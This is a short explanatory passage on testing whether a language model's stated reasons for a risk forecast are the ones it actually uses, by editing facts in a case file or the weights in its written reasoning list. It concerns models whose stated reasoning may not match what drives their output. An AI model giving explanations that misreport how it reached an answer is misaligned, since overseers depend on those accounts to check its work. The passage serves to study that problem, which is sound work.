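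A model's stated reason may be true even if removing it from one file doesn't change the forecast. If a man was recently in a fight and has nowhere to live, and either fact is enough for a verdict of "high risk", removing one won't change the verdict. Asking for a probability instead of a verdict makes a true reason less likely to look false, and so does repeating the test on many files.

If changing a fact in the file changes the forecast, the model still may not have used its written list, because the fact may affect the forecast directly. To check, a researcher can leave the file unchanged and edit the list, changing the weight given to the sister from "low" to "high" before the model writes its forecast. If the forecast is 35 percent with either word, the model isn't using that weight.
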